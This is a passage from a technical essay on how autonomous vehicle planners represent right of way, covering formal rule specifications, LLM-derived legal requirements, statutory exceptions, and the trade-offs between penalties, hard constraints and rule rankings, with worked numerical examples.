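In words, whenever A enters the conflict zone while B has priority over A, B must not brake hard at any moment in the next three seconds. The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and ¬ means "not". The designer defines "hard", for example as braking at more than 2 m/s².

This version has two faults. B might brake for a cat, and the formula would blame A. And if the planner checks its own candidate manoeuvres with forecasts like PDM-Closed's, in which every other car keeps its speed, B never brakes, so the formula never detects a violation. Both faults disappear if the rule uses the braking that B would need in order to avoid A, as in the table above:

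G( enters(A) ∧ priority(B, A) → needed_braking(B, A) ≤ 2 )

The term priority(B, A) takes the most work to define. Under priority to the right, it is true only if B comes from the right, no sign or working light gives A priority, no police officer is directing traffic, B is not leaving a farm track, and B's driver has not waved A through. Each condition needs its own definition, which must match the law of the country where the car is driving. Defining the conditions separately lets lawyers and engineers read the formula, dispute one condition and change it without touching the rest.

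### Deriving requirements from the legal text

Experts have to write such formulas by hand and revise them whenever the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this work with a large language model. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the circumstances in which it applies, using a taxonomy of 227 labels such as "T-intersection".

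Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, then assigned the labels itself. Using only its general knowledge, it found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of those it assigned were right. For example, it tended to attach "intersection" to any provision that mentioned traffic lights. The researchers added a short trainable prompt for each label, after which 76% of the assigned labels were right and the model still found 95% of the correct ones. The F1 score, which combines the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.804, against 0.513 for the best alternative.

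The software then collects the provisions whose labels all fit a given traffic scene, and the model rewrites them as lists of what the vehicle must and must not do. Jian and colleagues compared these lists with lists written by people for 896 distinct types of scene. The F1 score for overlap in wording was 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, about twice the best alternative in each case (0.364 and 0.390). Without help, the same model scored 0.234 on obligations, although it did well on questions from the Chinese driving-licence exam. It was evidently much better at reciting rules than at working out when they apply.

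These scores don't measure how often a car would yield correctly. Overlap in wording is a particularly weak test for right of way, because a mistake can be as simple as swapping the two parties. "Car A yields to car B" and "car B yields to car A" match perfectly on single words and score 0.8 on pairs of neighbouring words. A single unnecessary label can also make the software skip a rule that applies, because the software retrieves a provision only if all its labels fit the scene.

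Jian and colleagues also put their method in a vehicle, where a monitor compared the movements of the car and the surrounding traffic with the derived requirements and flagged violations as they happened. They used it at a national competition in China in which 20 autonomous driving systems from research institutions drove on real roads among virtual vehicles and pedestrians. Experts confirmed the flagged violations.

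More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic going straight on at junctions without lights, and pedestrians at marked crossings. In addition, 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems treat other road users only as physical objects and don't represent who has priority. That fits the result, but the test measured only behaviour, and a system with a correct rule and a poor forecast could have failed in the same way. These were also research systems, tested in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, so the figures don't measure how often commercial robotaxis fail to yield in ordinary traffic.

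### Exceptions within the law

A planner that applied only the default rules would often be wrong, because traffic law contains exceptions to them. These exceptions differ in what the vehicle has to perceive.

Under section 36 of the German code, police directions override every other rule and sign, although drivers must still take care. An officer with arms stretched out sideways stops the traffic approaching from the front and back and releases the cross traffic. A raised arm means that everyone should wait for the next signal, and that vehicles already in the junction should clear it. The software therefore has to distinguish an officer giving signals from a pedestrian making a similar gesture.

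When traffic lights fail, the priority rules apply again. California treats a junction with dark signals much like an all-way stop. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, when two vehicles enter together, the driver on the left yields to the vehicle on the immediate right, except that a driver whose road ends at the junction yields to traffic on the road that continues. In Britain, rule 176 of the Highway Code tells drivers to treat the junction as unmarked and take great care. Robotaxis have had trouble with dark signals.

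Section 35 of the German code exempts the police and fire service from the traffic rules when their duties urgently require it, and ambulances when great haste is needed to save a life, always with due regard for public safety. A driver with a green light therefore cannot assume that a fire engine on the cross street will stop. Other drivers must also make room for emergency vehicles, and when motorway traffic is at a standstill, they must form a free lane between the leftmost lane and the one next to it.

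Priority also lapses when the junction is blocked. Section 11 of the German code forbids drivers from entering a junction in slow-moving traffic if they would have to wait inside it, even with priority or a green light. Article 18 of the Convention applies the same rule at green lights if a driver "will probably be obliged to stop". An autonomous vehicle must therefore predict whether it would have to stop in the junction, and a planning horizon of four seconds may be too short to show whether the queue on the far side will move.

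A priority holder may also waive its turn, and countries differ on what counts as a waiver. In Germany, a driver may rely on a waiver only after reaching an understanding with the person giving way, usually by eye contact or a gesture. This requirement is still in the code as amended in January 2026, according to Gesetze im Internet. In Austria, according to the road code on the legal site JUSLINE, stopping a vehicle for any reason waives its priority, except for trams at their stops. Other drivers may not simply expect a waiver, though, or assume that a second priority holder will give way because the first did. Read literally, the Austrian rule breaks the four-car circle, since all four drivers have stopped and waived their priority, but it leaves nobody with the right to go first.

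A simulation by Li and colleagues shows why the warning about a second priority holder is needed. Three cars reached a junction together, and car 2 correctly waited for car 3. Car 1 had to yield to both, but its software ignored right of way and estimated how timid each driver was from their movements. It took car 2's wait as a sign of timidity and went ahead of it, although car 2 was yielding only to car 3.

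German waivers are difficult for a driverless car both to receive and to give. Its software has to recognise a wave and judge whom it is for. If the car is to give up its own priority, it cannot wave, and section 16 of the code allows headlight flashes and horns only for overtaking outside built-up areas and for warning of danger. It can stop and wait, but the other driver may not rely on that alone.

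### Whether a vehicle may ever break a rule

All these exceptions are lawful. In a 2018 consultation on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, also asked whether such a vehicle should ever be allowed to depart from a rule. Their examples were mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and edging forward through pedestrians who are in the way.

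Human drivers sometimes break traffic rules for good reason, which is an argument for letting autonomous vehicles do the same. A driver who puts two wheels on an empty pavement to let an ambulance past is unlikely to be prosecuted, while a car that never does so holds up the ambulance. Pedestrians who know that a car will always stop can block it for as long as they like, so a car that never edges forward may not get through a busy street. Jian and colleagues, whose work is about obeying the law, also want future systems to have flexible ways of handling safety-critical situations where a temporary breach may be justified. Some planning software already relaxes its rules when a vehicle is stuck.

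Opponents can reply that a programmed breach differs from a human one. A driver decides about one pavement that they can see, and the police or a court can judge that decision afterwards. A designer decides in advance for every vehicle in a fleet, including those whose sensors have missed somebody. The harm would also fall unevenly. Blind people rely on pavements being free of cars, and edging forward works by making pedestrians afraid of being hit, which is worst for those who can't move quickly. The competition results add a practical objection, at least for research systems, because a vehicle that can't reliably yield to pedestrians at a marked crossing is a poor candidate for permission to push through them.

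Much of the pressure to let autonomous vehicles break right-of-way rules disappears once their software represents the law properly. Driving round a stalled car, accepting another driver's wave to go first and proceeding with care at an unlit traffic signal are all lawful. Some conflicts remain, such as when an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light. Under Rule 219 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while obeying all traffic signs, and should avoid mounting the kerb. The code also warns that its rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance", and advises drivers to give way whenever that can help to avoid an incident.

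The main British statute on self-driving vehicles in 2026 is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, and the Act defines "legally" as with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". It doesn't list rules that a vehicle may break. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle commits an infraction while driving itself, the company responsible for it answers to the regulator, which can order changes, impose fines or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

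## Penalty, hard constraint or ranking: choosing the form of the rule

Once a designer has settled when A must yield to B, they must express that duty in a form the planner can compute with. Let C(m) = D(m) + a·J(m) + b·K(m) be the cost of a manoeuvre before any right-of-way rule applies. This is the utility function from the first section with its sign reversed and its penalty term removed. The designer can then build the duty to yield into A's choice of manoeuvre in at least five ways.

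| Form | What A's planner does |
|---|---|
| Flat penalty | minimises C(m) + w·R(m) |
| Penalty scaled to the harm | minimises C(m) + u·H(m), where H(m) is the delay or discomfort that m causes B |
| Reshaped utilities | minimises a version of C(m) in which priority alters the cost of changing course or speed |
| Hard constraint | minimises C(m) among the manoeuvres with R(m) = 0 |
| Ranking | compares K(m) first, then R(m) or H(m), and only then delay and comfort |

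In most encounters, all five make A wait a few seconds while B passes. Their results differ when B does not move or when A sees B too late to stop.

### A flat penalty

The flat penalty needs little information. The planner has to determine who has priority and whether A would enter the conflict zone too soon, but it doesn't have to estimate how much B's driver minds waiting. The penalty is also easy to inspect and adjust.

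If a rule is scored only as kept or broken, every violation counts the same. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues illustrate this with a speed limit of 45 km/h in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a 2019 paper from the self-driving company nuTonomy. A naive rule scores 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise, so a car that has to exceed the limit once can go on exceeding it, by any margin, with no further penalty. They recommend measuring how long the car spends above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess, so that a car that must break the rule breaks it as little as possible.

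The same change works for right of way. In the earlier example, A pulled out from a standstill and forced B to brake at 2.2 m/s² if B was 20 metres away, or at 3.3 m/s² if B was 15 metres away. Suppose the designer sets the legal limit at 2 m/s². A flat penalty would be the same in both cases, say 4 seconds. A graded penalty of 5 seconds for each m/s² above the limit would be 1 second in the first case and 6.5 seconds in the second, which is closer to how B's driver would see it.

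Grading the penalty also matters after a mistake. If A has already rolled into B's path, a flat penalty applies equally to every manoeuvre still open to A, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A graded penalty still favours whichever manoeuvre gets A out of B's way soonest.

### A penalty scaled to the harm

Naumann and Stiller (2017), in *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, go a step further and measure the violation by what it costs the priority holder. Their planner scores combinations of trajectories, one for each vehicle, and looks for the combination with the lowest total cost. Each vehicle's own cost is small while the ride is comfortable, rises faster once it becomes uncomfortable, and rises exponentially close to the limits of what the vehicle can physically do. When vehicle i has priority over vehicle j, the planner adds a further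 term:

G_row = u × (comfort cost of i + discomfort cost of i)

The priority holder's discomfort therefore counts 1 + u times and everyone else's counts once. If delay stands in for discomfort, the two-car costs from the crossing game give these totals:

| Joint cost, in seconds of delay | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 20,000 or more | 4 + 4u |
| A waits | 4 | 16 + 8u |

When u is 0, the two orderly outcomes tie at 4. When u is above 0, the lawful outcome, in which A waits and B goes, has the lowest total. A tiny u is enough only because both cars lose the same amount by waiting. If A had a queue behind it and the planner counted its wait as 10 seconds, u would have to exceed 1.5 for A to give way, since 10 must be less than 4(1 + u).

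Naumann and Stiller tested the method in simulation on a left turn at a T-junction and on a narrow stretch of road. At the T-junction, the lowest-cost combination always followed the rules and left the vehicle with priority undisturbed. On the narrow stretch without signs, the vehicle closer to the bottleneck went first, and adding a sign could reverse that order. Under the scaling, A may also go first if it can cross without disturbing B, because B's cost is then the same whether or not A goes, much as the legal definition of giving way allows. If A is too close to stop but B can still brake, the planner has B give way, because a crash has a higher cost than breaking the rule.

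A's planner can find the combination of actions with the lowest total cost, but B's driver has not agreed to minimise that total, which is why Naumann and Stiller let A follow the plan only if it still has a safe fallback. Suppose instead that A decides alone, adding u times B's delay to its own. If B goes, A prefers waiting, at a cost of 4, to a crash. If B waits, A's cost is 4u if it goes and 8 + 8u if it waits, so A goes for any u. When A goes, B's best reply is still to wait. The unlawful equilibrium, in which A goes and B waits, therefore remains however heavily A weighs B's delay.

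This also makes the form flexible. A goes when B waits because ending the standoff shortens B's delay. That reasoning is sound if B has stalled or its driver is waving A through, but not if B is waiting because A looked likely to push in.

A designer can separate these cases by penalizing A only for the delay it causes, compared with what would have happened if A had kept out of the way. If A pressured B into waiting, B would otherwise have crossed at once, so A's penalty is 4u. When u is above 2, this exceeds the 8 seconds A loses in a standoff, and the unlawful equilibrium disappears. If B has stalled, A's penalty is zero, but the planner must estimate why B is not moving, which it can't observe directly.

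### Reshaping everyone's utilities

Shu and colleagues' planner searches for a Nash equilibrium among all the road users at a junction. It gives each road user a number γ between −1 and 1, which changes how heavily that road user is penalized for deviating from its present motion. There is no penalty for going out of turn. Pedestrians and cyclists on the road get 1, a car facing a red light gets −1, and a road user with no particular claim to priority gets 0. Where priority is less absolute, as at a yield sign, cars get values between −0.25 and 0.25 that depend on their distance from the stop line.

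A function h turns γ into a multiplier:

h(γ) = 1 − 1.3γ if γ is 0 or more, and h(γ) = 1 − 10γ if γ is negative.

The planner multiplies the penalty for changing acceleration or steering by h and divides the penalty for straying from the planned position and speed by h. In one of the paper's examples, a car at a yield sign has γ = −0.05 and a car on the main road has γ = 0.05. For the car at the sign, h is 1.5, so the penalty for losing speed or position is a third lower than usual. For the car on the main road, h is 0.935, so that penalty is about 7% higher. The car at the sign therefore slows down more readily. A given change in γ changes h almost eight times as much for the yielding vehicle as for the one with priority.

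This form has the advantage that priority also affects the forecast. Every road user in the game has a γ, so a planner with priority predicts that the others will give way, whereas PDM-Closed forecasts that they will all continue at constant speed. Shu and colleagues simulated a yield-sign junction twice with identical starting positions and speeds. The autonomous vehicle slowed down when the sign was on its own road and went first when the sign was on the other road. An earlier game-theoretic planner without traffic rules held back even when its vehicle had priority. The new planner spent less than 30% of each tenth of a second computing.

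They also drove a university shuttle bus through a junction with stop signs on two sides. The bus stopped at the line after three seconds, waited for an oncoming car to turn left and for a pedestrian to cross, and moved off three seconds later. It then kept its speed low for pedestrians on the far side. This single drive provides little evidence about the multiplier. A vehicle at such a stop sign has γ = −1 in their scheme, but the published formula for h covers only values from −0.25 to 0.25. A separate term in the utility function makes vehicles stop at the line, and that term probably explains most of the bus's behaviour.

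The form is also hard to interpret, because a γ of −0.05 cannot be converted into seconds of delay. Whether the unlawful equilibrium still exists depends on γ and every other cost in the game. To save computing time, Shu and colleagues also use γ as each vehicle's initial acceleration in the guess that starts the search. In a game with several equilibria, the starting guess can influence which one the search finds, so part of the lawful behaviour may come from that guess.

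### A hard constraint

A designer can also use a hard constraint that forbids A from going out of turn. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues, 2025) does this for overtaking on a race track. The car behind gains the right of way once it is within two car lengths of the car in front and at least half a car's width to one side. The leading car must then leave one and a half car widths free on that side, or whatever room was available at that moment if it was less. The overtaking car remains responsible for avoiding a collision.

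The leading car's duty applies only under certain conditions, so the optimiser needs a way to switch it on and off. The standard device is a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, together with a very large number. At the crossroads, B clears the conflict zone after about 3.85 seconds, and A's duty would read

t_A ≥ 3.85 − 1,000·(1 − δ)

where t_A is the moment at which A enters. If B has priority, δ is 1 and A may not enter before 3.85 seconds. If it doesn't, δ is 0, and the condition becomes t_A ≥ −996.15, which every manoeuvre satisfies. Variables of this kind make the optimisation much harder to solve, because the software may have to work through many combinations of zeros and ones.

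Prignoli and colleagues simulated 100 overtaking attempts on the Modena circuit. A planner that accounted for the leading car's duty to leave space completed 96% of them, while one that predicted a fixed path for the leading car completed 29%. The second planner abandoned the attempt wherever the ideal line crosses from one side of the track to the other, because it predicted that the leading car would follow that line and close the gap. A binding rule therefore also helps the other car, which can plan on the space being there. The result depends on a leading car that always obeyed and had access to the overtaking car's whole planned path. Real road users are less reliable, as the observations at Swedish bicycle crossings showed.

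A hard constraint gives no guidance when no manoeuvre satisfies it. For example, A may be moving at 10 metres a second, 8 metres from the conflict zone, when B comes into view from behind a hedge. Braking at 5 m/s², A needs 10 metres to stop. Every manoeuvre breaks the constraint, so the optimiser finds no solution when the choice between braking and clearing the junction quickly matters most. Prignoli and colleagues provide no fallback for such cases, and they acknowledge that their game may have no equilibrium if the rules are badly designed.

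Their limit on the space owed means the leading car never has to create room that did not exist when its duty began. A junction rule could similarly oblige A to yield only if A could still stop when B came into view. That keeps the problem solvable, but in the hedge example no rule would apply to A, and only the collision term would determine what it does.

A hard constraint acts like an infinite flat penalty, so it also leaves A stuck behind a stalled car unless R(m) depends on how much A makes B brake.

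### A ranking

Censi and colleagues avoid the hedge problem by treating no plan as infeasible. If every outcome is terrible, the vehicle must choose the least terrible one. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. The designer then ranks the rules by priority and may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less severely.

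A ranking that puts all the rules in a single list, from most to least important, is called a lexicographic ordering because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter that differs. The following ranking puts collision risk first, then excess braking forced on B, then delay.

| Manoeuvre | Collision risk above tolerance | Excess braking for B | Delay for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap | 0 | 0 | 20 s |
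| Pull out now | 0 | 0.2 m/s² | 0 s |

The two manoeuvres tie on collision risk and waiting does better on braking, so the planner waits. Delay plays no part in the choice, which would be the same if the delay were an hour. With the graded penalty of 5 seconds for each m/s², pulling out counts as 1 second and waiting as 20, so A pulls out.

The column is headed "above tolerance" because, if the top rule compared raw probabilities, a risk of 10 in a million would always beat one of 11 in a million, and the rules below it would almost never have any effect. Censi and colleagues define their clearance rule with such a threshold, so that any distance beyond it counts as full compliance. The designer of a ranking needs no exchange rates between rules, but still has to choose these thresholds, which serve much of the same purpose.

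In one nuTonomy experiment, the order of the rules changed which vehicle a car planned to hit. Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of a Renault Zoe, one of them in the car's own lane and facing the wrong way. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the other lane, because that gave it more distance to brake. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above the rest, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, which meant a harder impact but one for which it was not at fault. A designer who ranks right of way above the severity of a crash would get similar behaviour at junctions.

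The company's production software used about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, and considered the order of everything in between open to discussion. They also argued that regulators, rather than engineers alone, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate.

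### Why large weights only imitate a ranking

A planner that scores a short list of candidates, such as the fifteen in PDM-Closed, can apply a ranking exactly by sorting the list. Planners that adjust steering and acceleration continuously have no list to sort. To apply the ranking exactly, they would have to solve one optimisation problem for each level, fixing each result before solving the next, many times a second. A common shortcut is to solve a single problem in which each level has a much larger weight than the level below.

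Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built such a controller at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts its rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. For every tenth of a second in its three-second horizon, each tier has a slack, a number that records how far the car exceeds the limits in that tier. The controller minimises

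10⁸·s₁² + 10⁵·s₂² + 10²·s₃² + s₄²

summed over the horizon, along with some terms for smooth driving. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, so the problem doesn't become unsolvable because two traffic rules conflict.

The weights are far apart, but a large enough gain in a lower tier still outweighs a small loss in a higher one. Driving 0.1 m/s above the speed limit adds a penalty of 10⁵ × 0.01 = 1,000. Changing the acceleration 4 m/s³ faster than the comfort limit allows adds 10² × 16 = 1,600. If it had to choose between the two, the controller would speed slightly, which a true ranking of these tiers would never permit. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that their weights create a bias towards the higher tiers but provide no guarantee.

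The squares add a second departure from a ranking. Suppose that A saves 2 seconds for every m/s² of excess braking it forces on B, and let s be that excess. With a linear penalty of 5 seconds for each unit, A's net cost is 5s − 2s, which is lowest at s = 0, so A obeys the rule exactly. With a squared penalty of the same weight, the net cost is 5s² − 2s, which is lowest at s = 0.2. In general the minimum lies at

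s = c / (2ρ)

where c is the saving per unit and ρ the weight. Raising ρ to 100 shrinks the violation to 0.01, but no finite weight removes it. The reason is that a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. At a weight of 5, a violation of 0.01 costs A 0.0005 seconds and saves it 0.02, forty times as much.

A linear penalty avoids this, because above a certain finite weight it enforces the rule exactly whenever the rule can be met. But the plan changes abruptly at that weight, which causes trouble for the numerical solver. In the example, A takes nothing from B if the weight is above 2 and as much as it can if the weight is below 2. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squared penalties because they made the solver markedly more reliable, and accepted that plans would fall slightly short of full compliance even with the safety rules.

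For right of way, the vehicle would regularly make the priority holder brake slightly harder than the designer's limit allows. That is tolerable if the designer knows about it and can tighten the limit to compensate. If the expected excess is 0.2 m/s², for example, the formula can use a limit of 1.8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 complicated scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles, each lasting about 19 seconds. They measured compliance by the share of time steps without a violation. The controller averaged 93.6% on sixteen safety and traffic rules, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver's recorded path and 91.5% for their version of PDM-Closed. However, compliance fell by 2.9 percentage points on staying off impassable surfaces and by 2.3 on speed limits, mostly in the scenes where the controller strayed furthest from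 the human's route.

The separation between tiers did matter. The shortfall against the human replay grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points with all four weights set to 10⁴, and to 1.03 with all four set to 10⁸. Raising all the weights together therefore gains nothing, because the important rules are protected by the ratio between their weights and the others. Even so, the controller exceeded its road-edge limit, a safety rule, on 4.9% of time steps, compared with 1.6% for its speed limit, which is a tier lower.

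None of this shows how the method handles yielding, because the controller has no constraint for it. The controller gives way to cars because they are in its path, regardless of who has priority. Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation have no counterpart in the optimiser, including stopping at stop signs, yielding at pedestrian crossings and yielding to vehicles with priority. The controller still complied with the last of these on 96.1% of time steps, against 95.1% for the human replay, a difference that could be due to chance. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute the score to the constraints on collisions, road edges and route. Time steps with no other vehicle nearby also count as compliance.

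Their catalogue of evaluation rules also ranks the two yielding duties very differently. Yielding to pedestrians at crossings is on level 8 out of 10. Yielding to vehicles with priority is on level 1, the second lowest, together with limits on jolting and sideways acceleration. Level 2, above it, has a rule against averaging less than half a metre a second over two seconds, which applies after the first five seconds of the scene. A planner that followed this order strictly would go out of turn rather than stand still at a yield sign. The catalogue served only to score the drives, but it shows how one carelessly placed rule can make a ranking contradict the law.

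### Relaxing the rule when the car is stuck

Each of these forms can be criticised as rigid, because a designer fixes the weights or the order before the car meets a broken-down lorry. PDM-Closed, for example, multiplies a candidate's score by zero if the candidate leaves the drivable area, and the planner can't change lanes, so it can stay stuck behind an obstacle permanently.

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD, which can change lanes and recalculates its possible routes at every step. When RAD detects a blockage, it lowers its penalties for driving against the direction of a lane and for leaving the drivable area, so that it can steer round the obstacle. On a set of scenes from InterPlan, a benchmark that includes blocked roads, lowering these penalties raised RAD's score from 90.2 to 93.0. Across the full benchmark RAD scored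 72 and PDM-Closed 42, though most of that gap comes from RAD's other improvements.

The switch does not change any yielding rule, and RAD's scoring formula has no right-of-way term for it to lower. Relaxing the lane rules still affects priority, because a car that moves into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van usually has to give way to the traffic in that lane. RAD's terms for collisions and time to collision will keep the car from driving into an oncoming vehicle, but the formula has no penalty for failing to give way.

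Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, take a more general approach, in which an agent may break rules and ranks its illegal plans by how badly they break them. Each violation adds 1 to 3 penalty points to a plan's total. In normal mode the agent looks for the plan with the fewest points and uses travel time to break ties. In emergency mode it puts time first. On their map of a small town with 14 locations, one trip took 67 time units and incurred no penalty points in normal mode. In emergency mode it took 30 time units and incurred 15 points, because the agent drove down a "Do not enter" street and sped on every stretch.

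The emergency plan also shows the weakness of a flat penalty. Exceeding a speed limit by 20 miles an hour adds 3 penalty points, and exceeding it by more adds no extra, so the agent drove at 85 where the limit was 25. The only safeguard that held in both modes covered crossing pedestrians and stopped school buses. Tummala and Inclezan gave these rules a very high penalty and added a hard constraint against any plan that incurs it. In one emergency scenario the agent still stopped for pedestrians, while an earlier framework that looked only for the shortest plan did not. The town contained no other moving cars, so the experiments don't test how such an agent would behave towards a car with the right of way.

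In this framework, a person decides whether there is an emergency. If the car made that decision, it could be wrong. Wrongly relaxing right of way is more dangerous than wrongly relaxing lane markings, because it puts the car in the path of someone who expects it to wait.

The simplest trigger is a timer that lowers the penalty once A has waited for, say, 30 seconds. But in steady cross traffic, the timer would lower the penalty when the junction is busiest, even though nothing is blocked and A is waiting its turn. Two cars with the same software could also stop at the same moment, run out their timers together and set off together.

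A trigger based on B's behaviour can fail too. B may have stopped for a pedestrian whom A can't see, and a planner that classifies B as an obstacle would then drive round it into the crossing. A queue at a red light looks much like a row of parked cars. Better perception reduces these errors but can't rule them out, because A infers that B has broken down from the fact that it hasn't moved for a while, and B would also stay still if it were waiting for a good reason.

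Penalizing A for the delay it causes B handles this uncertainty better than a switch does. The penalty falls gradually as evidence that B has stalled builds up, whereas a switch removes it all at once on a yes-or-no judgement. Suppose that u is 3, so that A's penalty for taking B's turn is 12 seconds if B was about to go. If A estimates a 50% chance that B has stalled, the expected penalty is 6 seconds, and at 90% it is 1.2 seconds. Neither method accounts for the hidden pedestrian, so the terms that protect people on foot have to stay at full strength whatever the planner concludes about B.

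## Setting the size of the penalty

Most of the forms described so far require the designer to choose a number. In the flat penalty, that number is k, which sets both how long a car will wait and how much extra crash risk it will accept to avoid going out of turn. If k is 20 seconds and a crash counts as 10,000 seconds of delay, car A will wait up to 20 seconds or accept an extra crash risk of up to 1 in 500. Raising k to make the car more patient therefore also makes it more willing to risk a crash to follow the rule, so k can be too large as well as too small. The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative.

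### A lower and an upper limit

Suppose A is waiting to cross a busy main road. Its planner looks H seconds ahead and finds no gap, so every candidate that waits costs H, the longest delay the planner can register. If A pulls out, the next driver on the main road is sure to brake, so there is no crash risk and the only cost is k. A therefore waits only if

k > H,

which means a k of more than 8 for a horizon of 8 seconds.

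With k at 5, A forces its way in as soon as the planner runs. With k at 9 it waits until a gap appears, even if that takes ten minutes. As in the crossing game, the penalty matters only when A is nearly certain that the other driver will brake, since a crash risk of one in a thousand would add 10 seconds to the cost of pulling out. (The limit of 8 matches the threshold that removed the unlawful equilibrium from the crossing game, but only because a standoff there also cost 8 seconds.)

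Now suppose A is entering a junction when B, which has priority, comes into view late from behind a parked lorry. A can brake hard, which costs 4 seconds of delay and carries a 2% chance that the car behind runs into it. Or A can clear the junction ahead of B, with a 0.1% chance that B hits it from the side. A rear-end crash costs 2,000 seconds and a side crash 10,000. The totals are

braking: 4 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 44
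clearing: k + 0.001 × 10,000 = k + 10

Car A clears the junction if k is below 34. If k is above 34, it brakes and obeys the rule, but this is less safe because its expected crash cost is 40 seconds instead of 10.

| k | Main road, 8-second horizon | Main road, 40-second horizon | B seen late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | forces in | forces in | clears the junction |
| 20 | waits | forces in | clears the junction |
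| 37 | waits | forces in | brakes, at greater risk |
| 50 | waits | waits | brakes, at greater risk |

With an 8-second horizon, any k between 8 and 34 gives good behaviour in both situations. With a 40-second horizon, k would have to be above 40 and below 34, so no single value works. A designer may want the longer horizon, for instance to plan for a gap that will open in fifteen seconds. But a longer horizon lets more delay count against the penalty, while the danger of braking hard stays the same. Ranking crash risk first, the rule second and delay third would handle both situations at any horizon, given sensible thresholds.

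The upper limit of 34 also applies only to this particular encounter. If the car behind A keeps more distance, so that the chance of a rear-end crash is only 0.6%, the cost of braking falls to 16 and the upper limit on k falls to 6, which is below the lower limit even for the short horizon. Clearing the junction is still slightly safer. Any useful k will make the planner choose the riskier option in some encounter of this kind, so the practical question is how much extra risk it may take on. In this example the extra risk never exceeds k − 4 seconds of expected crash cost, which is a reason to set k only a little above the lower limit. With a k of 9, A would accept at most 5 extra seconds of crash cost, equivalent to a 1 in 2,000 chance of a side crash.

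### Pricing crashes and violations

Both limits depend on the crash costs. If the two crash costs were ten times larger, braking would cost 404 and clearing would cost k + 100, so the upper limit would rise from 34 to 304. Even a 40-second horizon would then leave a wide range between the limits.

There is a good case for larger penalties. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every term in money, because terms in the same unit need no weights. They found this easier than expected for some outcomes. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If an hour of delay is worth 20 dollars, a crash penalty of 10,000 seconds is worth about 56 dollars. If one side crash in a thousand killed somebody,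 the deaths alone would justify a penalty of about 2 million seconds.

However, forecasting errors matter more when the crash penalty is higher. If the penalty for a side crash is 100,000 seconds and the planner overestimates the crash's probability by one in a thousand, crossing looks 100 seconds worse than it is, and A passes up good gaps. With a penalty of 2 million seconds, the same error adds 2,000 seconds. The accuracy of the planner's forecasts therefore limits how high a designer can set the penalty. Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where a planner that can't yet drive well may learn to stay parked if the collision penalty is heavy.

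Setting a penalty for the violation itself is harder. Knox and colleagues point out that the legal consequences include fines, time lost to the police and the courts, and sometimes prison, with no obvious conversion between them. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which simulates vehicles that may break the Highway Code, lists what a human driver might consider: the chance of being caught, the chance of an accident, the time saved and the size of the fine. Suppose that the police fine one violation in 2,000 and that the fine is 200 dollars. The expected fine is 10 cents, equivalent to 18 seconds of delay, which happens to lie between 8 and 34. If the police halved their checks, the equivalent delay would fall to 9 seconds, but B's driver would have to brake just as hard.

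### Weights set by hand

Designers rarely derive their weights from limits like these. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. For eight of the ten, they learned how the reward function had been designed. In all eight cases, the designers had added up weighted terms and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the car drove satisfactorily.

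Knox and colleagues object that weights chosen this way suit the learning algorithm, training time and test scenes the designer used, and that nobody knows what effect they have elsewhere. The objection is especially strong for right of way, because situations like the late sighting of B are rare. A designer who tests on ordinary junctions will notice a car that forces its way in and raise k until it stops, but will see no reason in those tests to lower k again.

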